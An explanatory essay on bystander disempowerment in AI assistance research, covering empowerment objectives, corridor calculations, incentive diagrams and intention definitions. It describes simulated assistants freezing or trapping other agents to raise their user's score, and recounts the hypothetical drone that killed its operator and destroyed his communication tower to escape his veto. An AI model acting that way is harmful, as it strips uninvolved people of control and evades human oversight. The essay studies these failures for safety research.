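# When an AI assistant learns to disable a bystander because it helps its user

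## Assistants, bystanders and measured objectives

An AI assistant usually works for one person in a place that other people share. Its designers may train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher score. The score typically measures only how well that one person fares, so the assistant could learn to stop somebody else from acting simply because doing so raises the score. AI safety researchers study this problem in terms of side effects and badly chosen objectives. More recently, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes it as bystander disempowerment.

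One widely shared example turned out to be hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone sent to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. In Hamilton's account, the drone therefore killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. After the story spread, Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023) reports that he called the scenario a "thought experiment" from outside the military and said that the Air Force had tested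 no weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports a similar denial from an Air Force spokesperson on 2 June.

Hamilton added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but the person telling a thought experiment decides what the drone learns, so the story can't show whether real learners do anything similar. The drone in the story also had a lot to gain from killing its operator, because he could veto a strike. A bystander has no veto, and it is much less clear what an assistant would gain by disabling one.

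### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning an *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and the *environment* is everything those actions affect. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and acts according to its *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A number then comes back, the *reward*. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

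E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1.

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore still be worth learning if it increases later reward by changing what can happen a few steps on. Yang and colleagues trained their assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves the policy over many updates and limits how much each update can change it.

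Nothing in this procedure separates acceptable means from unacceptable ones. An action that raises the expected sum becomes more likely, whatever else it does.

Yang and colleagues mention the case of a nurse's robotic assistant that gets in a patient's way. Suppose a hospital ward has a robot that clears corridors and opens doors for one nurse. The robot is the *assistant*, the agent that engineers train to act on behalf of one person. The nurse is the *user*, whom the literature also calls the principal. A patient who is learning to steer a powered wheelchair along the same corridor is a *bystander*, another agent in the environment whom the robot does not serve and whose interests its objective leaves out.

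The hospital wants good care, but the engineers need a number to train the robot. They might choose how many rooms the nurse reaches in an hour. That number is the *measured objective*, or proxy, for what the hospital wants. The patient can affect it, for example by blocking the nurse's way, but it doesn't include the patient's own progress down the corridor. Researchers call it reward hacking when a robot raises the number while making care worse. But the robot could also harm the patient while helping the nurse as its engineers intended.

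### Why some researchers train assistants on empowerment

Rooms per hour is a crude measure, and using it requires the engineers to know what the nurse is trying to do. With a *goal-inference objective*, which is more flexible, the assistant infers the goal itself. It watches the person, estimates the probability of each goal the person might have, and earns reward for bringing the person to the likely one. This works well if the assistant's guess about the goal is good.

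In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when an assistant guesses its user's goal badly. They placed a simulated person on a grid, walled in by blocks too heavy for the person to move, with an assistant that could move them. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. With the person at the centre of the grid and a block on each side, goal inference succeeded in every trial when the assistant considered only two candidate goals and one of them was the true goal. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was not one of the two, and to 50% when the assistant treated every space on the grid as a possible goal.

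The failures happened because an assistant that was wrong or unsure about the goal sometimes put a block on top of it. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the two stayed like that until time ran out.

Du and colleagues' alternative was an assistant that made no guess about goals and tried to increase the person's control over the environment. It succeeded in every trial, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, against about 2.6 under goal inference with the short and correct list. The comparison somewhat favors the alternative, because goal inference never did worse than 90% when the person started in a corner, and the simulated person, unlike a real one, had no way to protest when a block landed on the goal. Still, it seems right that an assistant that commits to a wrong guess can leave its user worse off than one that keeps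 the user's options open.

The measure of control that Du and colleagues used comes from *Empowerment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), who objected that designers of adaptive systems had to invent and adjust a new utility function for every task. They looked for something more general by considering quantities that seem to be good for an agent whatever its goal, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee or money for a person. They argued that having more of any of these gives the agent more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that a player with more available moves is, on average, better off.

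Simply counting moves will not do, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to information theory. Let A be the person's action and S′ the state that follows some time later. The *mutual information* between them is

I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and four equally likely outcomes have two. H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state when the observer does not know what the person did. H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows. The difference measures how much the person's choice determines the later state.

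Suppose a person is in a room with three doors, each leading to a different room. The person can stay or try one of the doors, and chooses each of these four options equally often.

- With every door unlocked, the person ends up in one of four places, so H(S′) is 2 bits. The action fixes the place exactly, so H(S′|A) is 0. Empowerment is 2 bits.
- With every door locked, all four actions end in the same room. There is nothing to be uncertain about, both terms are 0, and so is empowerment.
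- Suppose instead that somebody picks the person up and puts them down in one of the four rooms at random. H(S′) is 2 bits again, but knowing what the person tried to do does not help to predict the place, so H(S′|A) is 2 bits as well. Empowerment is 0.

The last case shows why the subtraction is needed. A person whom others move around may see a lot of the building without controlling any of it. Extra doors do not necessarily help either. Du and colleagues draw a robot that operates four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two.

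Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the maximum of I(A;S′) over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so it measures what the agent could control. Yang and colleagues drop the maximum and use the mutual information under the policies the agents follow, which they call effective empowerment. If only one of the three doors is unlocked, a person who still tries all four actions equally often has about 0.8 bits of effective empowerment. The maximum is 1 bit, reached by splitting the time equally between staying and using the open door. The difference is small here but can be large. Yang and colleagues compare two agents in separate locked rooms, one of which has a key, and write that the key-holder has the higher effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of the maximum, but strictly read, it is true of effective empowerment only if the key-holder's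 policy gives leaving some probability.

Salge and Polani (2017) stress in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that empowerment measures potential influence, not what actually happens. They propose it as a general guide for robots around people, including for protecting a human partner, but note that it is not a complete account of ethical behaviour.

The fullest case for empowerment as an assistant's objective comes from Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. People often act badly by their own lights, they point out, and may change their goals or not know them, so any model of what a person wants is likely to be somewhat wrong, and an assistant that optimises a wrong model can do damage. Their own method estimates empowerment from learned predictions of where the person's actions lead. This let them go beyond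 small grids to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also prove a result that ties empowerment to what the person gets out of it:

√(empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β expresses how reliably the person picks the better action and e is the usual constant, about 2.72. More empowerment thus guarantees the person at least a certain average reward.

The guarantee needs a long time horizon and assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is much harder to accept. A nurse, for example, wants to be at a bedside more often than in the linen cupboard. The guarantee also covers only the average over many imaginary people with different goals, so a particular user could do worse than that average.

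A further assumption, that the assistant works with only one person, matters more for bystanders. Du and colleagues had one assistant and one person on their grid, and Myers and colleagues also describe one robot and one human. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) observed in an earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, that empowerment research had assumed such one-to-one settings, although a care robot may well work among family members and other caregivers. The later paper adds that when studies of this kind did include other agents, they treated them as the user's adversaries. There is also research on assistants with several principals, but those assistants are supposed to serve all of them.

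Empowerment is attractive mainly because the assistant doesn't have to infer what its user wants, but the objective also leaves out what anyone else wants. The user's I(A;S′) rises by the same amount whether the corridor that provides the new options was empty or was taken from somebody using it. Goal inference omits bystanders too, since the assistant infers only the user's goal.

### Three ways to harm a bystander

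The simplest way for an assistant to harm a bystander is to leave an obstacle where it is. In one of the gridworld layouts that Yang and colleagues examined, the bystander began in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move any box, but it left that one in place because the user's goal never appeared in the corner. They call this "omission". On the ward, an example would be a supply trolley that already blocks the patient's door and that the robot never moves.

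Whether an assistant disempowers a bystander by failing to help depends on what the assistant is compared with. Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as how far the bystander's empowerment falls below what it would be under a reference policy, and their reference is an assistant that acts at random. A random assistant will sometimes move the box, so an assistant that never moves it leaves the bystander in the corner worse off than the reference would. If the reference were an assistant that does nothing, the bystander would not count as disempowered.

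An assistant can also move an obstacle into the bystander's way. In the same experiments, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Another rearranged boxes into a narrow gap and stayed in it. The ward robot would do something similar if it cleared the trolley out of the nurse's path and parked it at the patient's door. The patient could still steer the wheelchair as well as before, but would have fewer places to go.

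Finally, the assistant can act on the bystander, which is *direct intervention*. Yang and colleagues gave some of their assistants a *freeze action* that stops the bystander from moving for three time steps. The ward robot's equivalent would be a signal that locks the wheelchair's brakes. A bystander who stays frozen for the whole period measured by the formula ends up in the same position whatever they try to do. Their control over where they end up is therefore zero, even in open surroundings, whereas a badly placed box usually leaves them some control.

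Hamilton's imaginary drone used both of the more active methods. It intervened directly by killing the operator, and it changed his surroundings by destroying the tower so that his orders no longer arrived. The penalty in the story applied only to the killing.

Direct intervention, such as freezing a bystander, is harder to explain as an accident than a badly placed box. An assistant has reasons to move boxes that have nothing to do with the bystander, and some boxes will end up in bad places. Freezing a bystander helps the user only by stopping the bystander from acting. If training makes an assistant freeze a bystander much more often than chance would, the freezing probably raised its score. Yang and colleagues did see repeated freezing, although the amount depended heavily on the objective.

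It is less obvious why keeping a bystander still would help. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, an earlier study of empowerment with several agents, may help explain it. An agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose actions it cannot accurately predict. As a result, simulated agents that maximised their own empowerment kept away from unpredictable neighbours and avoided collisions. An assistant with a freeze action could instead make a neighbour predictable by freezing it.

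## Why freezing another agent can raise the user's score

Making a neighbour predictable does not always help the user. It depends on where the neighbour stops and how the designers measure the user's freedom. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how both matter.

### A corridor with three cells

A user stands in the middle cell of a three-cell corridor. At each step the user tries to go left, tries to go right or stays put, each with probability 1/3. A bystander moves at random between the right-hand cell and an alcove beside it, and is equally likely to be in either. If the user tries to go right while the bystander is in the right-hand cell, the user stays in the middle. Nothing ever blocks the left-hand cell. The user's assistant can freeze the bystander but can do nothing else.

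If the assistant leaves the bystander alone, the user ends up on the left with probability 1/3, on the right with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and in the middle the other half of the time. The uncertainty about the user's final position is

H(S′) = (1/3) log₂3 + (1/6) log₂6 + (1/2) log₂2 ≈ 1.459 bits.

Only part of this uncertainty comes from the user. The user's action determines the final position if the user stays or goes left, but trying to go right leaves two equally likely positions, which is one bit of uncertainty. The user tries to go right a third of the time, so H(S′|A) is 0.333 bits, and the user's effective empowerment is 1.459 − 0.333 = 1.126 bits.

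When the bystander blocks the user's move to the right, the result is the same as staying put, so the bystander adds noise to the user's control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the subtracted term, H(S′|A), as the part of empowerment that encourages actions with predictable outcomes. In this corridor, only the bystander makes outcomes unpredictable.

Now suppose the assistant freezes the bystander in the alcove. Each of the user's three actions leads to a different cell without fail, so H(S′) is log₂3 and H(S′|A) is zero. Empowerment rises by 0.459 bits, or about 41%, to 1.585 bits.

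Freezing the bystander in the right-hand cell instead lowers the user's empowerment, to 0.918 bits. This also removes the noise, because a move to the right now always fails, but the user can no longer enter that cell. Klyubin and colleagues saw the same effect with a box in the middle of an open grid, where an agent that could not push the box had lower empowerment in the cells nearby.

An assistant that froze the bystander at a random moment would catch them in each place half the time, and the user would average 1.252 bits, which is still better than 1.126. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, give the general inequality behind this result: averaged over the possible states of the world, an agent's empowerment is at least as high when the state is known as when it is unknown. They state it for the maximum over all ways of acting, but it also holds for effective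 empowerment as long as the user's choices do not depend on where the bystander is.

Removing noise explains only the smaller part of the gain, at least in this corridor. Predictability alone raises the user's score from 1.126 to 1.252 bits. The remaining 0.333 bits, nearly three quarters of the gain, come from keeping the bystander out of the cell. An assistant that announced the bystander's next position before the user moved would also give the user 1.252 bits on average, without freezing anybody.

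An assistant that can see the bystander would do better to wait and freeze them once they step into the alcove. If the freeze lasts three steps, the user is back in the middle cell at each step, and γ is 0.9, that single action earns 0.459 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 1.24 bits of discounted reward. An assistant that learned to freeze for this reason should therefore do so mostly when the bystander is out of the way.

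A bystander who can choose freely between the cell and the alcove has one bit of empowerment, and being frozen for the whole period reduces that to zero. The user gains 0.459 bits, so their combined empowerment falls, but the assistant's score includes only the user's part.

### Four goal-free measures, and one with a goal

In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four objectives that make no reference to the user's goal. One was effective empowerment. The other three are cheaper to compute, because they depend only on where the user ends up and not on what the user tried to do: the entropy of the user's final position, its variance, and the number of cells the user can reach. The variance comes from Du and colleagues, who needed something fast enough to use while a real person was at the controls. Number the cells −1, 0 and 1, and the corridor gives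 these values:

| What the designers measure | Bystander moving | Frozen in the alcove | Frozen in the cell | Frozen at a random moment (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment (bits) | 1.126 | 1.585 | 0.918 | 1.252 |
| Entropy of final position (bits) | 1.459 | 1.585 | 0.918 | 1.252 |
| Variance of final position | 0.472 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Number of reachable cells | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
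| Chance of arriving in one step, user heading right | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Entropy counts the bystander's interference as part of the user's freedom. It doesn't subtract the 0.333 bits that empowerment does, so a well-timed freeze adds only 0.126 bits, just over a quarter of what it adds to empowerment. Variance has a similar fault. Du and colleagues say that their variance-based stand-in for empowerment assumes noise is the same size everywhere and much weaker than the person's own influence. A bystander who interferes only with moves to the right breaks the first assumption, and one who blocks half of those moves makes the second less plausible. Even without a bystander, the stand-in did somewhat worse than empowerment. A person boxed in at the centre of their grid needed an average of 6.7 steps with the stand-in and 4.8 with empowerment, and the stand-in's inaccuracy occasionally led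 the assistant to block the goal.

Freezing the bystander in this corridor does not increase the number of cells the user can reach. The user can already reach the right-hand cell half the time while the bystander is moving, and the count ignores how often a cell is reached. More generally, if the bystander might have stood still anyway, freezing them cannot make a new cell reachable. When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment in its original form is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it is equivalent to the count. The two measures differ when outcomes are noisy, which is exactly when freezing raises the user's empowerment. In practice, freezing might still raise the estimated count slightly, because a limited number of simulated runs can miss cells that the user seldom reaches.

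The last column may matter for learning. An assistant at the start of training has not yet learned when to freeze. If it freezes at random moments, the user's empowerment rises on average, while entropy, variance and the count all fall. Under those three measures, freezing doesn't raise the score, and may lower it, until the assistant learns to time it. Freezing should therefore appear more readily under empowerment, although three cells are weak evidence for this prediction, and an algorithm that learns separately about each situation might find the timing quickly anyway.

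How often the user tries to go right also matters. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) warn that mutual information under equally likely actions can be close to zero even when the agent has a real choice. In their example, 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. The mutual information is about 0.05 nats, less than a tenth of a bit, although the agent can choose between two distinct effects, which would give one bit if they were equally likely. Yang and colleagues' effective empowerment can have the same weakness. In the corridor, a user who tries to go right only one time in fifty, and splits the rest of the time equally between going left and staying, gains about 0.07 bits when the assistant freezes the bystander in the alcove. Under the original definition, which takes the maximum over action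 probabilities, the gain does not depend on the user's habits. The user's empowerment is 1.170 bits when the bystander moves, 1.585 when it is frozen in the alcove and 1 when it is frozen in the cell.

The bottom row of the table is for an assistant that works from a goal. A well-timed freeze doubles the chance of arriving in one step if the user wants to go right, but has no effect if the user wants to go left, because nothing was in the way. An assistant that assigns probability p to the user wanting to go right and 1 − p to left therefore expects a freeze in the alcove to add p/2 to the chance of arrival.

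An assistant trained on empowerment earns the same 0.459 bits in both cases, so it could freeze a bystander to protect an option the user doesn't intend to use. This is some evidence against calling empowerment the more cautious objective, since goal inference gives no reason to freeze a bystander who is nowhere near the user's route. But when the bystander is in the way, a goal-inference assistant that is confident about the user's goal also has a strong incentive to freeze them. The corridor example can't show which kind of assistant would freeze people more often.

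### When stopping somebody pays

Freezing a bystander raises the user's score only if the bystander affects where the user ends up. If the bystander were in the right-hand cell only one time in fifty, freezing them in the alcove would gain the user about 0.05 bits, and freezing a bystander in another building would gain nothing. The bystander's effect also has to be harmful. Freezing a bystander who holds a door open for the user would lower the user's score.

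Freezing the bystander must also help the user at least as much as anything else the assistant could do at that moment. The corridor assistant has nothing else to do, but most assistants do, and they can't move a box during a step they use to freeze someone. In the example, the freeze is worth choosing only if no other action at that moment would bring the user more than about 1.24 bits. One would expect assistants to freeze bystanders in narrow places shared by several people, because bystanders often get in the way there and there may be little else that helps.

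The score also has to leave out the bystander's loss. If the corridor assistant's reward were the sum of the two people's empowerment, the freeze would lower that reward by 0.541 bits at each step.

The user's and the bystander's goals need not conflict. The user in the corridor may be on the way to the left-hand cell while the bystander likes walking up and down. In Yang and colleagues' gridworlds, each person earns a reward for reaching their own goal, whatever the other person does. Yang and colleagues also give an office example, in which a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and good time slots, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate. The manager has nothing against the team, and the assistant need not know it is causing trouble.

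There is some support for this reasoning outside grids. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, model each agent as the sender on a noisy channel to its own future, with the other agents' actions as interference. Reduced to a single dimension, their formula is

empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference)).

With a signal of 3, a background noise of 1 and no interference, the formula gives one bit. If a neighbour adds interference of 2, it gives half a bit, and freezing the neighbour would restore the other half. Freezing can only help here, because the neighbour contributes interference and takes up no room. It helps less reliably in the corridor, where a person who stops in the wrong place becomes an obstacle.

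Shah and colleagues then applied the model to two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon, each with a motor at its hinge. Each pendulum's controller chose the action that would most increase that pendulum's influence over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger than the other, the stronger pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were about equal, both pendulums could stand upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did. Restraining a neighbour can evidently benefit an agent even when no one has given it an action for that purpose.

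Each pendulum acted to increase its own empowerment, though, and its controller computed each action directly instead of learning. Shah and colleagues came closer to the assistant's situation when they had one pendulum act to increase the other's empowerment. The helped pendulum could then stand upright in some cases where its own motor was too weak to do it alone. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, they had 99 act to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the others lined up with one another and gave up much of their own freedom of direction. In both experiments, any loss from helping fell on the helpers, since there were no bystanders.

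One agent's gain does not always require another's loss. Salge, Glackin and Polani summarise work by Philippe Capdepuy on agents that each try to increase their own empowerment in a shared world. In some of his scenarios, one agent could gain only at another's expense, but in others, selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment. They add that nobody had yet formally worked out which scenarios lead to which outcome.

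### From single actions to a whole run

The corridor case involves one action, but a trained assistant takes many, and some may benefit the bystander. In the revised version of their paper, Yang and colleagues give a condition under which the total harm to the bystander outweighs the benefit.

They begin by adding up a person's effective empowerment over all the steps of a run, with later steps discounted. Call the total J, with a subscript for the user or the bystander. In these terms, disempowerment is a lower J_B than under the reference assistant. They then define Q(s, a), which is the total a person can expect if the assistant takes action a in state s and afterwards follows its usual policy. Each assistant action has two numbers attached to it:

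- user gain: g_U(s, a) = Q_U(s, a) with the learned assistant − the average Q_U in state s with the reference assistant
- bystander loss: ℓ_B(s, a) = the average Q_B in state s with the reference assistant − Q_B(s, a) with the learned assistant

An action is a *local tradeoff action* if the user gain is at least δ_U and the bystander loss is at least δ_B, with both thresholds positive. Freezing the bystander in the alcove easily qualifies. Suppose the learned assistant does this at every step of an endless run, the reference assistant never freezes anyone, the user is always in the middle cell, and γ is 0.9. With discounting, the endless run counts as 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps, so the user gain is 4.59 bits and the bystander loss is 10 bits.

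The *excess tradeoff mass*, η, is a sum over the states that the learned assistant visits, with later visits discounted. Each visit adds the probability that the learned assistant chooses a local tradeoff action in that state minus the probability that the reference assistant does, or zero if the difference is negative. In the corridor, the learned assistant always freezes and the reference assistant never does, so η is 10.

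The theorem (4.3 in the paper) also needs a bound, ε_out, on how much the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. Its conclusion is that the learned assistant disempowers the bystander if

η × δ_B > ε_out.

The proof compares the bystander's losses with its gains. Every local tradeoff action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ_B. The learned assistant takes η more of these actions than the reference does, so the bystander loses at least η × δ_B. It gains at most ε_out elsewhere. If η × δ_B is larger than ε_out, the bystander ends up with less empowerment than under the reference.

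This calculation double counts the bystander's losses. The loss attached to each action is already a long-run figure that includes the effects of all later freezes, so adding it up over every step counts those freezes repeatedly. In the corridor, δ_B can be as high as 10, so η × δ_B comes to 100 bits, although the bystander loses only 10, one at each of the ten discounted steps.

The error can change the verdict. Imagine that the assistant first does the bystander a favour worth 20 bits and only then starts freezing. The bystander comes out ahead, since 20 is more than 10. But 20 is far less than 100, so on a plain reading of the condition the assistant has disempowered the bystander. (Starting to freeze one step later lowers the 10 and the 100 by a tenth each, which makes no difference.)

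The full proof avoids this problem by writing the bystander's overall loss as the sum of the local losses minus an offset, and assuming that the offset is no larger than ε_out. In the original corridor, without the favour, the offset has to be 90 bits just to undo the repeated counting. With such an offset the theorem is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumption. Checking that the offset is small enough would require knowing nearly everything about how the bystander fared under each assistant, which would be enough to compare the two totals directly.

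The definition of a local tradeoff action is also looser than its name suggests. Because Q includes what the learned assistant does later, an assistant that waits for one step and then freezes the bystander can be taking a local tradeoff action while it waits. The definition compares an action with what the reference assistant would do, not with the best harmless alternative, so an action can qualify even when the harm to the bystander isn't what helps the user. In one case from Yang and colleagues' first version, an assistant pushed a box sideways and shut the bystander in a hallway. This raised the user's empowerment and left the user better off than the reference assistant would have, but the user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped aside.

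A bottleneck that the assistant controls is a special case of the theorem. Suppose the bystander can reach most of the building only through one doorway, and the user has more control when it is shut. Shutting the doorway is then a local tradeoff action, and an assistant that does so often enough will disempower the bystander, subject to the same proviso about the offset. In the first version, Yang and colleagues wrote that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person or robot can pass through at a time. The revised version is more general, which seems right, since a freeze needs no bottleneck. With freezing, a narrow space mainly affects how much the user gains, because people get in each other's way more often there.

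None of this predicts what training will do. η describes a trained assistant, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it in advance from the layout and the objective. The user's gain is part of the definition of a local tradeoff action, but δ_U does not appear in the inequality, and the proof does not link a higher score for the user to more frequent tradeoffs. An assistant might raise the score just as well by clearing a path. It might never try a freeze at the right moment, or its training might reward a poor estimate of the user's empowerment. If that estimate came from simulated runs in which the bystander always keeps moving, even the corridor assistant would get no extra reward for a freeze.

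## Side effect, means or reward hacking

If the assistant does learn to freeze the bystander, the kind of failure depends on how the bystander's loss relates to the user's gain. A *side effect* is a change the assistant causes that contributes nothing to its measured objective, so the assistant could avoid it without making the user worse off. If the harm is instead a *means* to the user's gain, avoiding it leaves the user worse off, and training on the user's score alone will keep favouring it. Either kind of harm may also be reward hacking, depending on what the designers wanted.

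A hypothetical shift on the hospital ward helps to distinguish a side effect, a means and reward hacking. If the robot leaves the patient alone, the nurse reaches a room on her list 10 times and the patient reaches a place he wants to go 10 times. If the robot locks the wheelchair's brakes whenever the patient is about to get in the nurse's way, the nurse's total rises to 12 and the patient's falls to 4.

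### The box in the hallway

In Yang and colleagues' first version, an assistant used a box to shut the bystander in a hallway. Trapping the bystander seems to be a side effect, because the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. Freezing the bystander looks different because it moves no boxes and opens no path. If it helps the user at all, it presumably does so by keeping the bystander still.

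Neither judgement is quite secure. The hallway case shows that the user had another equally good option, but it doesn't rule out that trapping the bystander helped the user. Pushing the box may have helped by keeping the bystander out of the user's way, while stepping aside would have helped by clearing a path. Even if both options helped equally, pushing the box could have helped only because it trapped the bystander. A better test would be to leave the box where the assistant pushed it, let the bystander out by another exit and see whether the user's score falls.

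A freeze could also be a side effect. An assistant might have no separate action for doing nothing, in a layout where moving any box would hurt the user. It might then freeze the bystander only because doing so leaves the boxes alone. The bystander would lose just as much, but their immobility would not affect the user's score.

### Paths through the bystander

*Causal influence diagrams* make the question more exact. A diagram of this kind has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility (here, the measured objective) and nodes for other things that can vary, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the freeze, the diagram is a single line:

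assistant's action → bystander's movement → user's position → user's score

The diagram of the hallway needs a second route, from the assistant's action to the box's position and then to the user's position. Another arrow runs from the box's position to the bystander's movement, because the box shuts the bystander in.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. They imagine that the agent could choose its effect on one variable, X, separately from all its other effects. The agent has the incentive if that choice would matter. More formally, there must be some action d such that, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

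E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

U is the utility, and everything except X's value, and whatever follows from it, stays as the optimal policy would have it.

On the ward, let X be the patient's movement and d the action of leaving the patient alone, and suppose that freezing him is the robot's only optimal policy. Under that policy, the nurse arrives 12 times. If the patient moved as though the robot had left him alone, but everything else stayed the same, she would arrive 10 times. Because these numbers differ, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the patient's movement. In the hallway, the same calculation would be done with the bystander released and the box left in place, which is the test suggested above.

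Everitt and colleagues also prove a rule that needs no numbers. A diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The freeze diagram has such a path. If there were no arrow from the patient's movement to the nurse's position, perhaps because the patient is in another building, no numbers could produce the incentive. The robot might still affect the patient in some regular way, but their definition excludes such side effects.

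The path also breaks if the robot cannot affect the patient. The nurse would still do better if somebody else stopped the patient, so the patient's movement has what Everitt and colleagues call positive value of control, but the robot can't obtain that value. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), criticises a previous definition for overstating an agent's incentives by including events the agent could not bring about. Adding a freeze action can therefore give the robot an incentive it did not have before, even though the patient is no more of a nuisance.

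The rule is weaker than it may sound, because "admits" means only that at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create the incentive. The numbers in a particular building may not. The hallway diagram also admits an incentive if the bystander can get in the user's way, so the rule can't distinguish the hallway from the freeze. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure the relative strength of incentives and that the diagrams struggle with causal relationships that change over time, which limits their use for modeling people who block each other only when they happen to meet. The definition also concerns optimal policies, and a trained assistant may be far from optimal. A path through the bystander therefore shows that an incentive to freeze is possible, but not that training will lead the assistant to act on it.

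The utility node also has to be the score that the assistant actually receives in training. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks and may therefore show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions earns nothing. Estimating the user's freedom from simulated runs in which the bystander keeps moving could accidentally remove the reward for freezing the bystander in the same way. But each simulation presumably starts from the real bystander's current position, which an earlier freeze may have determined, so a weaker path from freezing to reward can remain.

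### What the assistant intends

An incentive concerns what would be useful to an optimal agent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's intention as the reason it chose its action. The definition does not require conscious thought. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

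In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He therefore intends the payment but not the damage to the car, although he knew the fire would cause both.

To apply this to the ward, suppose the wheelchair will stop at the right moments whatever the robot does. The nurse would then still make 12 arrivals if the robot left the brakes alone, so the robot intends the patient to stop. Now suppose the patient is certain to make only 4 arrivals, because most of the rooms he wants are locked, but he still moves around the corridor and gets in the way. The robot would still do better by freezing him, so it doesn't intend his lost arrivals.

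In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) find the same distinction in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and somebody can pull a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. Under their definition of intention, which Ward and colleagues build on, the person who pulls the lever intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend him to die, if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death. If the model has one variable for both, the person intends the death.

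The way the modeller draws the diagram therefore partly determines whether an assistant that freezes someone intends to disempower him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it is appropriate to use one variable for both a hit and a death when a person can't even imagine the hit without the death. A freeze seems close to that case. Locking a patient's brakes takes away his control over where he goes for as long as they stay locked, and it would be odd to excuse the robot because it intended only to lock the brakes. The arrivals he misses later are easier to separate from the freeze.

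The frozen patient also differs from the man on the loop in that the nurse would do at least as well if the patient were absent, whereas without the man the trolley would go on to kill the five. In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished harming people because their presence is useful from harming them because they are in the way, and he thought the first was harder to justify. For bystanders, the distinction matters mainly because it suggests less harmful substitutes. A second corridor, or a warning that let the nurse and the patient avoid each other, might help the nurse as much as freezing the patient does, but a plan that needs the man's body on the track has no such substitute.

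Both definitions have trouble with the hallway case. Each compares the agent's action with a set of reference actions and counts an outcome as intended only if fixing that outcome is necessary to make a reference action as good as the one chosen. Stepping aside was already as good for the user as pushing the box, without fixing any outcome. If stepping aside is a reference action, the definitions wrongly imply that the assistant intended nothing by the push, not even helping its user. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the reference actions and regard doing nothing as a natural choice in many cases. Compared with doing nothing, the push did help the user, and it makes sense to ask whether trapping the bystander was part of the reason.

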